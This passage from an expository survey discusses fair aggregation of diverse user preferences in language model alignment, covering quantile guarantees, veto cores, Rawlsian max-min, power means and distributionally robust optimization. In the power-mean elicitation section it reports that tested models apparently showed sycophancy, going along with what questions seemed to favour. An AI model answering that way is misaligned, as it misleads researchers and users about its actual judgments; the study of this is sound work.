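| Each wants one response only | 10 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Each wants one response only | 100 | 0.01 | 63% |
| Each dislikes one response only | 10 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Each dislikes one response only | 100 | 0.99 | 37% |

The users with the better rank get almost nothing, while those with the worse rank get almost everything. When there are many responses, most lotteries give each one little probability. A user who wants a single response gets very little from most of these lotteries, so a lottery can beat most of them and still give that user very little. The 1/e theorem therefore can't replace a guarantee of minimum utility.

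Limiting the policies' KL divergence from the reference model makes the comparison more sensible. Without a limit, the policies include lotteries over every string the model could write, and their centroid mostly produces gibberish. The policies within the limit also form a convex body, so Grünbaum's inequality applies to them, and their centroid is within the limit too, so it would write about as fluently as the reference model. But the rank would then compare the policy only with others near the reference model, so a user whom all of those serve badly would still get a good rank.

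### Vetoes in fair division

When n people divide indivisible goods, they can't all be guaranteed a fixed share of utility, because with one good and two people, somebody gets nothing. The quantile guarantee of Babichenko and colleagues compares each person's bundle with a random one that contains each good with probability 1/n. They show that this is equivalent to asking how many allocations each person can be allowed to veto, with the same limit for everyone, if at least one allocation must always remain.

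If people may veto any allocations they like, each can be allowed to veto just under 1/n of them, since n people vetoing 1/n each could rule out every allocation. But suppose each person cares only about their own bundle and never minds getting more, so anyone who rejects a bundle must also reject every smaller one. Babichenko and colleagues prove that everyone can then veto about 1/(2e) of the allocations, or 18%, if a variant of the Erdős matching conjecture in combinatorics is true. They also show that nothing above 1/e is possible for large groups. With n people and n − 1 goods that are each worth something, someone always gets nothing, and a random bundle is empty with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e as n grows.

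In May 2026, when the conjecture was still open, *Thinned Quantile Shares Are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) closed the gap between these figures by showing that the same conjecture implies the full 1/e. The paper also proved a weaker guarantee without assuming the conjecture. For large groups, everyone can get a bundle at least as good as 90% of random bundles that contain each good with a tenth of the usual probability.

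A minimum is easier to guarantee for policies than for goods because expected utility is linear. This means each user can veto only a slice of the set of possible policies, cut off by a flat surface. A slice with less than 1/e of the set's volume never contains its centroid. If every user's slice is smaller than that, the policy at the centroid survives, however many users there are.

### Vetoes for coalitions

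A quantile guarantee promises the same rank to one eccentric user as to a third of the population. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives larger coalitions more power. Give every alternative a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A coalition T blocks an alternative a if there is a set S of alternatives that all members of T prefer to a, and

weight of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

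The core contains every alternative that no coalition blocks. A coalition of 30% of users can block an alternative if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In effect, the coalition can veto the 30% of alternatives that its members agree are worst. The small margin ε is necessary when there are infinitely many alternatives, but can be zero when there are finitely many.

Suppose ten users choose one of 100 responses that a model has written. Of these, 25 are short, 50 are intermediate and 25 are full derivations. Seven users like short responses best and full derivations least, and the other three have the opposite order. All ten are indifferent between responses of the same kind.

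- The three prefer 75% of the responses to any short one. This is more than 70%, so they block the short responses.
- The seven prefer 75% to any full derivation. They need only 30%, so they block the full derivations.
- Against an intermediate response, the three have 25% that they prefer, and the seven have a different 25%. Neither group has enough, so the intermediate responses form the core.

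A majority vote would choose a short response, which seven out of ten prefer to everything else.

The core is never empty, because vetoing in turn always leaves something in it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of Moulin's argument. In any order, each user deletes their least favourite remaining alternatives, with a total weight of (1 − ε)/n. After n turns, alternatives with a total weight of ε remain. Suppose a coalition T could block one of these, a, using a set S that all its members prefer to a and that has a weight of more than 1 − |T|/n + ε. No member of T deleted anything in S, because they would have deleted a first. The other users deleted at most a weight of (1 − |T|/n)(1 − ε), so more than ε of S must remain. This is impossible because all the remaining alternatives together weigh only ε, so no coalition can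 block a.

In the example, the seven delete the full derivations and then most of the intermediate responses. The three delete the short responses and then a few more intermediate ones, so only intermediate responses can survive.

As with any rank, the result depends on which responses the model writes. If 50 responses were short, 20 full and 30 intermediate, the three would prefer only 50% of the responses to a short one and couldn't block it, while the seven could now block the intermediate ones. The core would then contain only short responses. Chooi and colleagues use the mix of responses to measure how much influence each coalition deserves. They imagine a model that writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Because the insult is rare, even a small minority can block it, whereas a majoritarian rule might choose it if slightly more than half preferred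 it. But they accept that people must first find the mix acceptable. The mix could come from a model that hasn't yet had preference training, or from a model that writes from the point of view of randomly chosen members of the population.

With n users, the veto core guarantees each user a rank of only 1/n. Each of ten users can avoid their worst 10% of responses, but each of a million can avoid only their worst millionth. No rule that picks one fixed response can do better in general, because if there are n equally weighted responses and each user has a different least favourite, any choice is some user's least favourite. A lottery would soften this, since it could give each user their least favourite only one time in n.

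Alamdari and colleagues also apply the veto core to lotteries, where each user in turn cuts a slice from the polytope. A lone user's guarantee is still 1/n, less than the 1/e of quantile fairness, but a large group can demand more. In the running example, group A has 80% of users and prefers 36% of lotteries to the one with the highest minimum rank. A can block that lottery because 36% is more than the 20% it needs to block. The efficient lotteries in the core choose x with a probability between 0.18 and 0.42 and z otherwise, which gives B a utility between 0.35 and 0.49. The lottery with the highest product of utilities lies in this range. A developer who wants the highest rank for the worst-off group may therefore have to deny a large group the power that the veto core would give it.

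The weights given to candidates also affect how well the winner serves users overall. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, studies a family of veto cores in which these weights can be unequal. Users and candidates are points in space, and users prefer candidates closer to them. If all m candidates have equal weight, as in the proportional veto core, the total distance from users to the winner can be as much as 2m − 1 times the lowest possible, or 19 times with ten candidates. If each candidate's weight is proportional to its first-place votes, the ratio is at most 3, the best that any rule without randomness can guarantee. The first-place weighting protects minorities less, because a candidate that nobody ranks first, such as a compromise, has zero weight.

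### The veto core in federated learning

In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) apply that core to trained models because guaranteeing everyone a share of utility can be impossible when they all have to use one fixed model. In their example, two parties choose a point on a line. Each party's utility is 1 at its own end but falls to 0 well before the middle, so every point gives at least one of them nothing. A coin flip between the two ends would give each an expected utility of 1/2, but parties who want a single model can't use it.

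Ranks avoid this difficulty. The existence proof by successive vetoes needs only a way to measure the size of a set of models, and it works for neural networks as well as simpler models. The guarantee is also stronger for parties who agree. If a fraction α of all parties rank the models the same way, the chosen model has a rank of about α for each party in that group. This guarantee weakens gradually as their rankings diverge.

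A second example shows how a share and a rank can conflict. Ten parties must choose a point between 0 and 1. For nine of them, utility falls evenly from 1 at point 0 to 0 at point 1. The tenth party's utility rises to only 0.1 at point 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1 at point 1. To give the tenth party a tenth of its best utility, the group must choose a point of at least 0.9, which leaves the other nine with at most 0.1 each. The veto core instead requires a point no higher than about 0.1, which gives the nine at least about 0.9 each but the tenth at most about 0.01. Chaudhury and colleagues see this as an advantage because the tenth party may have noisy data. However, it leaves a user with unusual but genuine preferences almost no floor. Choosing point 0 with probability 0.9 and point 1 with probability 0.1 would avoid the conflict, giving the nine an expected utility of 0.9 each and the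 tenth 0.1.

Nobody can rank every possible neural network, so their algorithm, Rank-Core-Fed, works with a limited pool:

1. The parties train a model by federated averaging.
2. Each party moves that model's weights by random distances in the direction that most improves its own utility, and adds the resulting models to the pool.
3. In turn, each party deletes its least preferred models, slightly fewer than 1/n of the original pool.
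4. The server picks the model with the highest total utility from those that remain.

The experiments tested the algorithm on image classification, with 10 parties for handwritten digits and 100 for photographs of objects. Each group of parties had its images rotated by a different angle to make the parties disagree, with eight angles for high disagreement and two for low. The table gives the lowest rank that any party assigned to the final model. CoreFed is the earlier method that maximizes the product of utilities.

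| Data and disagreement | Federated averaging | CoreFed | Rank-Core-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Digits, low | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, high | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Photographs, low | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Total utility hardly changed. With high disagreement over photographs, for example, it was 36.81, against 36.73 for federated averaging. These ranks are far above the 0.1 and 0.01 that the theory guarantees to a lone party among 10 or 100, probably because a model that recognizes an object at one angle is also useful at others. Users who want opposite answers to a moral question have less in common than these parties did. The ranks also compare the result only with the models in the pool and the baselines, nearly all of which are close to the averaged model. A rank of 0.95 therefore means that the result beats most slight variations on one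 model, and a party that needed something very different would not find it in the pool.

### The response a user actually draws

A lottery can rank high among lotteries and still give a user a bad response. In *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025) judge a lottery by one response that the user might draw. Each user has a tolerance h between 0 and 1. The user's representative is the response at which the total probability, added up from the least favourite response, first exceeds h. Users compare lotteries by their representatives. The chance of drawing something worse than the representative is at most h, so the representative is a floor with a stated maximum failure rate.

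Suppose a user prefers a to b to c. The first lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the second gives them 1/3, 0 and 2/3. At a tolerance of 1/2, the first lottery's representative is b and the second's is c, so the user prefers the first lottery. At 2/3, the first's is still b but the second's is a, so the user prefers the second. One lottery's representative is at least as good as another's at every tolerance if and only if that lottery's expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that fits the user's ranking.

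A generous tolerance makes the guarantee almost meaningless. If a lottery gives each of the users' ℓ different favourites a probability of 1/ℓ, then at a tolerance of 1 − 1/ℓ every user's representative is their own favourite. With ten favourites, this guarantee fails nine times out of ten. At a tolerance of zero, the same lottery is judged for each user by the worst response it could produce. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that unless everyone has the same favourite, no lottery is efficient for every combination of tolerances.

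In the running example, the max-min lottery gives y a probability of 1/11. For group A, the lottery's representative is z when the tolerance is at least 1/11 and y when it is lower.

Randomizing can't help if every user's tolerance is below 1/m, where m is the number of possible responses. With three responses, for example, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/3. If everyone's tolerance is below 1/3, no user's representative can be better than that response, so giving it every time is at least as good for everyone. The same argument works for any m. Such users are effectively choosing a single fixed response, so the most any rule can promise a lone user is a rank of 1/n.

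## Rawlsian objectives: putting the worst-off first

A developer who knows only that some minimum exists still needs a rule for choosing a policy. Under the max-min objective, the developer chooses the policy whose worst-off user or group fares best. Researchers often credit this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, but he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and his replies to critics depend on that.

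### The difference principle

The difference principle in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". For example, an entrepreneur may have better prospects than an unskilled worker only if reducing the entrepreneur's prospects would leave the worker even worse off. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity come first, so a society can't trade them for higher incomes, even for its poorest members.

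If two arrangements are equally good for the worst-off, a fuller version of the principle, called leximin, compares them for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Rawls thought real institutions would rarely need it, because a change that greatly benefits people at the top can nearly always be made to help those at the bottom too.

To justify the principle, Rawls imagines people agreeing on rules for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or even what they will value in life, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. Equal shares are the obvious starting point, since nobody can expect more or has reason to accept less. But if some inequality would leave everyone better off than equality does, people who don't envy one another have no reason to refuse it. Those who gain least have, in effect, a veto over such inequalities.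 *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses Rawls's later defence, which appeals to reciprocity and again uses an equal division of income and wealth as the baseline for measuring gains.

Rawls also compares the principle to the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. In his example, a decision pays one of three amounts, in hundreds of dollars, depending on circumstances:

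- Decision 1 pays −7, 8 or 12.
- Decision 2 pays −8, 7 or 14.
- Decision 3 pays −5, 6 or 8.

The rule selects decision 3, which loses $500 at worst. If the circumstances were equally likely, decision 3 would pay $300 on average and the other two $433 each. Rawls agrees that the rule is usually a poor guide. He thinks it makes sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face intolerable outcomes under the alternatives. He argues that choosing principles for a whole society comes close to meeting all three conditions. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he nevertheless stresses that his standard of fair distribution is very different from the rule for uncertain choices, and gives reasons for the standard that don't rely on the rule.

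Training a language model rarely meets those conditions. A developer can estimate how many users want short answers, and an explanation of the wrong length is tolerable. The conditions are closer to being met when the model gives medical or legal advice, where a bad answer can do serious harm.

### From institutions to responses

The difference principle measures how well off people are by their "primary goods", which are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls chose these because a rational person wants them whatever else they want. Max-min training instead measures how well responses match each user's preferences. In the running example, group B (20% of users) is worst-off under the short answer x because it wants the full derivation y. Its members could still be rich, well educated and among the most advantaged people in society by Rawls's measure.

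Rawls also rejected judging each transaction separately. He distinguished the design of institutions from "allocative justice", which concerns dividing a given stock of goods among people who have known desires and did not cooperate to produce the goods. There he thought it natural to divide the goods by desire and need, or even to maximize total satisfaction. Choosing one response for users with known preferences looks more like allocative justice than institutional design, so Rawls's theory gives little direct support for using max-min to make that choice.

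One could answer that a widely used model has itself become a basic institution. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute among Rawls's readers over whether private companies can belong to the basic structure of society. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others include institutions whose effects are profound enough. Even on the broader view, the principle would apply to how AI changes people's prospects in life, which depends on much more than whether they like its answers.

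### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, but concluded that we should maximize average utility. If you are equally likely to turn out to be anyone, your expected utility is highest under the arrangement with the highest average utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that max-min leads to unacceptable decisions whenever it differs much from maximizing average utility.

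In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, even though it would do the other patient far more good. Harsanyi objects more generally that the worst-off person gets absolute priority under this principle, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses.

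The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose one response gives 999 users a utility of 1 and the last user 0.30, while another gives all 1,000 users 0.31. Max-min chooses the second response. One user gains 0.01 and the other 999 lose 0.69 each, so the average falls from 0.999 to 0.31. Lotteries don't help, because putting any probability on the first response lowers the last user's expected utility.

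Rawls considered a similar case, in which a billion dollars for the better-off depends on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replied that real institutions don't offer such choices, because equal liberty and fair opportunity limit inequality, and the better-off earn more only in ways that also help the worst-off, as when higher pay covers the cost of training. In his 1974 paper he added that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples don't depend on scale, since a health service must also decide whether to favour hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most or those who are most seriously ill. He asked how many people it would take for a different moral principle to apply.

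Rawls's point about which choices are available is stronger for economies than for language models. A productive economy can link the fortunes of rich and poor, but a short answer that pleases group A doesn't benefit group B. A developer can also move probability freely between responses, which is close to shuffling benefits without restriction, something Rawls said institutions don't allow. Harsanyi's objection is therefore more damaging to max-min training than to Rawls's theory. But Harsanyi accepted max-min as a useful approximation in some practical work, such as setting income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities.

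### Between the average and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum. The power mean connects them through a single number, p:

M_p = (Σ w_i u_i^p)^(1/p).

Here u_i is the utility of group i, which must be positive when p is zero or below, and w_i is the group's share of users. At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, which is the product of the utilities, each raised to the power w_i. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a set of axioms from Cyrus Cousins that only the power means satisfy.

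Halpern and colleagues give an example of why p matters. One response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the second has a geometric mean of 1.73 and a minimum of 1. The first response therefore scores higher for any p below 1.

The next table compares four responses for three groups of equal size, with the highest value in each column in bold.

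| Response | Utilities of the three groups | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | p = −2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10, 10, 1 | **7.00** | 4.64 | 1.71 | 1 |
| K | 9, 6, 3 | 6.00 | **5.45** | 4.45 | 3 |
| L | 7, 4, 4 | 5.00 | 4.82 | **4.54** | **4** |
| M | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4** |

As p falls, the best choice moves from J to K to L. Max-min ranks L and M equally, although L gives the first group 3 more and takes nothing from the others. Leximin ranks L higher because the two lowest utilities are 4 in both cases and L has the larger highest utility. The power mean at p = −2 is also higher for L than for M, because at any finite p a gain to one group still raises the mean.

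Group size counts at every finite p, but not at the minimum, where a group of 1% matters as much as one of 80%. A negative p still gives each group a floor. Since group i's own term can't exceed the whole sum,

w_i u_i^p ≤ M_p^p, and therefore u_i ≥ w_i^(1/|p|) · M_p.

A group that makes up 1% of users is guaranteed at least a tenth of the power mean at p = −2 and at least 63% of it at p = −10. A developer could therefore protect small groups substantially while still counting everyone else's gains.

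With lotteries, the developer must also decide whether to apply the objective before or after drawing the response. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when a generative AI tool should ask users for more information, applies a closely related family of objectives to realized outcomes. By this measure, the max-min lottery in the running example does worse than the intermediate answer z. The lottery's lowest realized utility averages 0.545 because it sometimes draws y, while z guarantees 0.6.

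No formula determines what p should be, but Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, developed a way to infer it from someone's choices. They work with losses rather than utilities, so p ranges from 1, which gives the average loss, to infinity, which gives the largest loss. Suppose two equally large groups lose 0 and 10 under one outcome and 6 each under another. The first outcome has the lower average loss (5 against 6), but the second has the lower maximum loss (6 against 10). Their power means are equal when p is about 1.36, so anyone who picks the first outcome has a p below that. Each answer narrows the range of possible values for p, and the next question tests a value within that range.

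Becquey and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, running 100 searches from each end of the range. The searches took at most about ten questions on average and never more than 25, but the results depended on the starting point. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared close to utilitarian when the search started at p = 1 and more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect sycophancy, with the models going along with what the questions seem to favour. A quick search can evidently produce a precise value of p even when a model has no stable preference.

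Changing the objective may also have little practical effect. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that predicted how much each member of a group would agree with candidate statements, then ranked the statements using different welfare functions. When people rated the results, the choice of function didn't have the predicted effects on the group's welfare. A better objective can't help much if the candidate statements are similar or the system predicts individual preferences poorly.

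### Comparing one user with another

Each objective assumes that people's utilities can be compared in some way. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the rules that work for any set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike and rank two options using only the utilities for those options.

| What can be compared between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
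| Nothing | None (Arrow's impossibility theorem) |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | Sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Minimum or maximum |
| Both levels and gains | Minimum, maximum or sum |
| Levels, gains and ratios, with a common zero | All power means |

Maximizing an average requires knowing whether one person gains more than another loses, while max-min requires knowing which of them is worse off. Rawls considered this an advantage of his principle. Once a society has identified its least advantaged group, it only needs to know which arrangement is better for that group, not by how much. He identified the group by its primary goods, some of which, such as income, are observable.

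Choices between responses don't provide such a common measure. As Alamdari and colleagues point out, a person's behaviour cannot reveal the right scale for their rewards, even though that scale can determine who appears worst-off.

This is why, in the first section, doubling B's fitted scores led max-min to cut B's real utility from 0.636 to 0.4. With doubled scores, z appears to be worth 1.2 to B and only 0.7 to A, so max-min lowers B's utility to raise A's. The lowest score measured in training would rise to 0.8 even though the worst-off group had lost out.

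Nash welfare avoids part of this problem, because doubling B's utilities multiplies the geometric mean of every policy by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to B's utilities can still change which policy is best. Neither change affects quantile rules, but as the previous section explained, those rules give little information about how much utility a user gets.

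### One prompt or all of them

A developer must also decide whether to take the minimum separately for each prompt or over everything a user asks. Suppose two users ask the same two prompts. For each prompt, the model can give a safe answer, worth 3 to each user, or an alternative that one of them likes much more.

| | Safe answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |
| Prompt 2 | (3, 3) | (6, 2) |
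| Total | (6, 6) | (8, 8) |

The safe answer has the higher minimum on each prompt, so applying max-min to one prompt at a time gives each user a total of 6. Applying it to both prompts together selects the alternatives and gives each user a total of 8, because each user loses 1 on one prompt and gains 3 on the other.

The worst-off user's total across all prompts is never lower than the sum of the per-prompt minimums, because every user gets at least the minimum on each prompt. A policy chosen to maximize that total gives the worst-off user at least as much as one chosen prompt by prompt. This is one practical reason to follow Rawls in not requiring every transaction to be fair in itself.

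The advantage depends on how often people ask each prompt. If prompt 1 is nine times as common as prompt 2, the first user gets 9 × 2 + 6 = 24 over ten requests from a model that always gives the alternatives, compared with 30 from the safe answers. An overall floor holds only for the mix of requests the developer assumed, whereas a floor on each prompt holds for any mix.

Designers can easily choose by accident whether the max-min rule applies to each prompt or to all prompts together. A system that generates several responses and picks the one with the highest minimum reward across groups applies the rule to each prompt separately. Max-min training usually averages each group's reward over all prompts first, so it applies the rule to those averages.

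### What people choose behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi made different predictions about what people would choose without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with an AI assistant to help. The four fields had different numbers of trees, so some positions were much better than others. The other three players were bots, although participants in most of the studies believed they were people.

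Participants chose whether to instruct the assistant to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning their position and others afterwards.

| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
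| 2 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | Charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger second and third studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The fifth study suggests that people respond partly to a verbal description of helping the disadvantaged, not just to the distribution of trees.

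Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off could now gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk.

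This is good evidence that people favour the worst-off more when they don't know their own position. It is weaker evidence for max-min training, because everyone in the game wanted more trees. Trees are more like Rawls's primary goods than like responses that some users like and others dislike. Participants also had only two options, and neither was a compromise that had done well in earlier research.

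Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income without knowing which income class they would be in. Twenty-three groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. One chose to maximize average income with no conditions, two chose to maximize it with a limit on inequality, and seven couldn't agree.

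The students' favourite principle largely avoids Harsanyi's objection. With a guaranteed utility of 0.3, the developer in the 1,000-user example would choose the response that gives 999 people a utility of 1 and the last person 0.30. In the running example, guaranteeing B 0.5 leads to a lottery that selects x with probability 1/6 and z with probability 5/6. Its average utility is 0.70, compared with 0.636 for max-min. The difficulty is that someone must decide how high the minimum should be, whereas under max-min the available responses determine it.

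Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, reran the students' experiment with groups of AI agents. Again, most groups (29 out of 33) chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose max-min. But the result changed with the underlying model and the language used to describe the agents. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose max-min and 15 chose the average with a minimum, while with American models, 4 chose max-min and 21 chose the average with a minimum. With agents described in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the average with a minimum, but in Spanish only 17 did and 15 reached no agreement. AI agents are therefore a poor substitute for asking the people a model will serve.

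## Distributionally robust optimization and group DRO

To apply the max-min objective, a developer must know how well each group fares, but the developer works with training examples and a loss for each one, a number that rises as the model does worse. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over these examples. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the average under their least favourable reweighting. Depending on which reweightings the developer allows, DRO can protect named groups, unlabelled groups above a certain size, or no group of users at all.

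### A game over the weights

Let P be the distribution of the training data, θ the model's parameters and ℓ the loss on one example. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the problem

minimize over θ the highest value of E_Q[ℓ], where Q can be any distribution in a set U.

Distributionally robust optimization is a two-player game in which a learner chooses θ, then an adversary chooses a distribution Q from the uncertainty set U to maximize the average loss. In most versions, the adversary can only change how much each existing example counts. If the worst-case average loss is v, the average loss is at most v under every distribution in U. So if U contains the distribution made up of one group's data alone, that group is guaranteed a minimum level of performance, expressed as an average loss of at most v.

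A small uncertainty set may not help a minority. In the running example, let each user's loss be 1 minus their expected utility, and let W be the largest weight that the adversary can put on B, the 20% who want the derivation y. At that weight, the average utility is 1 − W for the short answer x, 0.7 − 0.1W for the compromise z, and W for y. The highest average is x's when W is below 1/3, z's when W is between 1/3 and 7/11, and y's when W is above 7/11.

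| Largest weight on B | What the learner chooses | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | x | 1 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 7/11 | z | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Above 7/11 | y with probability 1/11, z with 10/11 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

If the adversary can raise B's weight only from 0.2 to 0.3, the outcome does not change. The outcome becomes the max-min lottery only if the adversary can raise B's weight to more than triple its original 0.2.

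### Choosing the uncertainty set

One common choice is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a certain divergence r of P. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under P, of (dQ/dP − 1)², where dQ/dP is the factor by which Q changes an example's weight. To single out a group with share α, the adversary multiplies its examples by 1/α and everyone else's by 0, which costs

α(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) = 1/α − 1.

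A ball of radius 4 therefore covers every group with at least 20% of the data, while covering a group with 1% requires a radius of 99. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the required radius is log(1/α), which is 1.6 for the 20% group and 4.6 for the 1% group. Wasserstein balls also let the adversary alter the examples themselves, but Duchi and Namkoong note that these balls are much harder to compute with.

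Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α comes from letting the adversary multiply any example's weight by at most 1/α. The third common choice, group DRO, requires group labels. U then contains all mixtures of the named groups, and the adversary chooses only how much weight each group gets.

Larger sets also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that with a chi-squared ball, the error in the worst-case loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n examples, much as in ordinary estimation. For one of the larger balls they study, the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

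### CVaR and unlabelled groups

The formula for CVaR is

CVaR_α = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. The best η is the loss that marks off the worst fraction α of the examples. CVaR is the average loss within that fraction.

It also limits the average loss of every group g whose share s is at least α. No loss exceeds η + (ℓ − η)₊, so for any η,

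average loss of g ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊ | g] ≤ η + (1/s) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊].

The second step holds because the group's losses above η are only part of the population's, and the third because s is at least α. Minimizing the right-hand side over η gives CVaR. The argument doesn't use group labels, so it covers groups the developer never thought of.

Suppose 80% of users have a loss of 0.2 and the other 20% have a loss of 1.0. The mean loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth is exactly the second group, so CVaR is 1.0. At α = 0.4, half of the worst 40% have a loss of 1.0 and half have a loss of 0.2, so CVaR is 0.6. This is lower than the second group's loss because, at α = 0.4, CVaR is only guaranteed to bound the average loss of groups that make up at least 40% of users. In the running example, the largest weight on B is 0.2/α, so CVaR training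 picks x when α is above 0.6, z when α is between 0.31 and 0.6, and the max-min lottery when α is below 0.31.

The guarantee can be very loose, because CVaR can be far higher than any group's average loss. Suppose every user has a loss of 1.0 on a fifth of their prompts and 0.2 on the rest. Every user, and therefore every group of users, has an average loss of 0.36, but CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.0 because it averages only the worst fifth of all users' prompts. A developer who keeps each user's comparisons together can avoid this by averaging each user's losses first and then applying CVaR to those averages.

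The chi-squared ball gives an even looser bound than CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if α is the smallest group's share, the worst group's loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)². In the 80/20 population with α = 0.4, that radius is 2.25, which lets the adversary put 80% of the weight on the high-loss users. The worst case is then 0.84, compared with 0.6 for CVaR. By the calculation above, a radius of 1.5 is already large enough for the bound to hold, and it gives a worst case of 0.75.

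Training on the tail can produce the model a developer would have chosen with group labels. Duchi and Namkoong consider groups whose data cluster around different points, with a model that must output a single point. Ordinary training picks the overall mean. As α falls toward zero, CVaR training moves the output to the point that minimizes the worst group's loss. With 80% of users centred on 0 and 20% on 1, the output moves from 0.2 to 0.5. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed a related procedure for all subpopulations of a given size. They found that it did well on unseen subpopulations when predicting word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

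### When badly served users leave

Ignoring a minority can also make the minority smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a service that retrains its model on data from its current users. In each round, a group's size is

current users × fraction who stay at their current loss + new arrivals.

Suppose a model outputs one number, one group of users wants −1, another wants 1, and loss is the distance from what a user wants. If the groups have 51 and 49 members, an output of −1 gives the lowest average loss. The first group then has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 2. If a fraction exp(−loss) of users stay, the first group keeps everyone and the second keeps 14%, so the second group counts for even less when the next model is trained. An output of 0 would give both groups the same loss, but minimizing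 average loss moves the output to the larger group's preference even when the groups differ only slightly in size.

Hashimoto and colleagues, citing Rawls's difference principle, replaced average loss with the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball of distributions. They proved that if this worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share of users falls below the minimum share used to set the ball's radius. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, one group usually lost accuracy quickly after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

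They also tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets that an earlier model had classified as African-American English or Standard American English. They built ten systems, using five mixtures of the dialects and two training methods, and asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with them. They then simulated the rounds from the workers' answers. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly.

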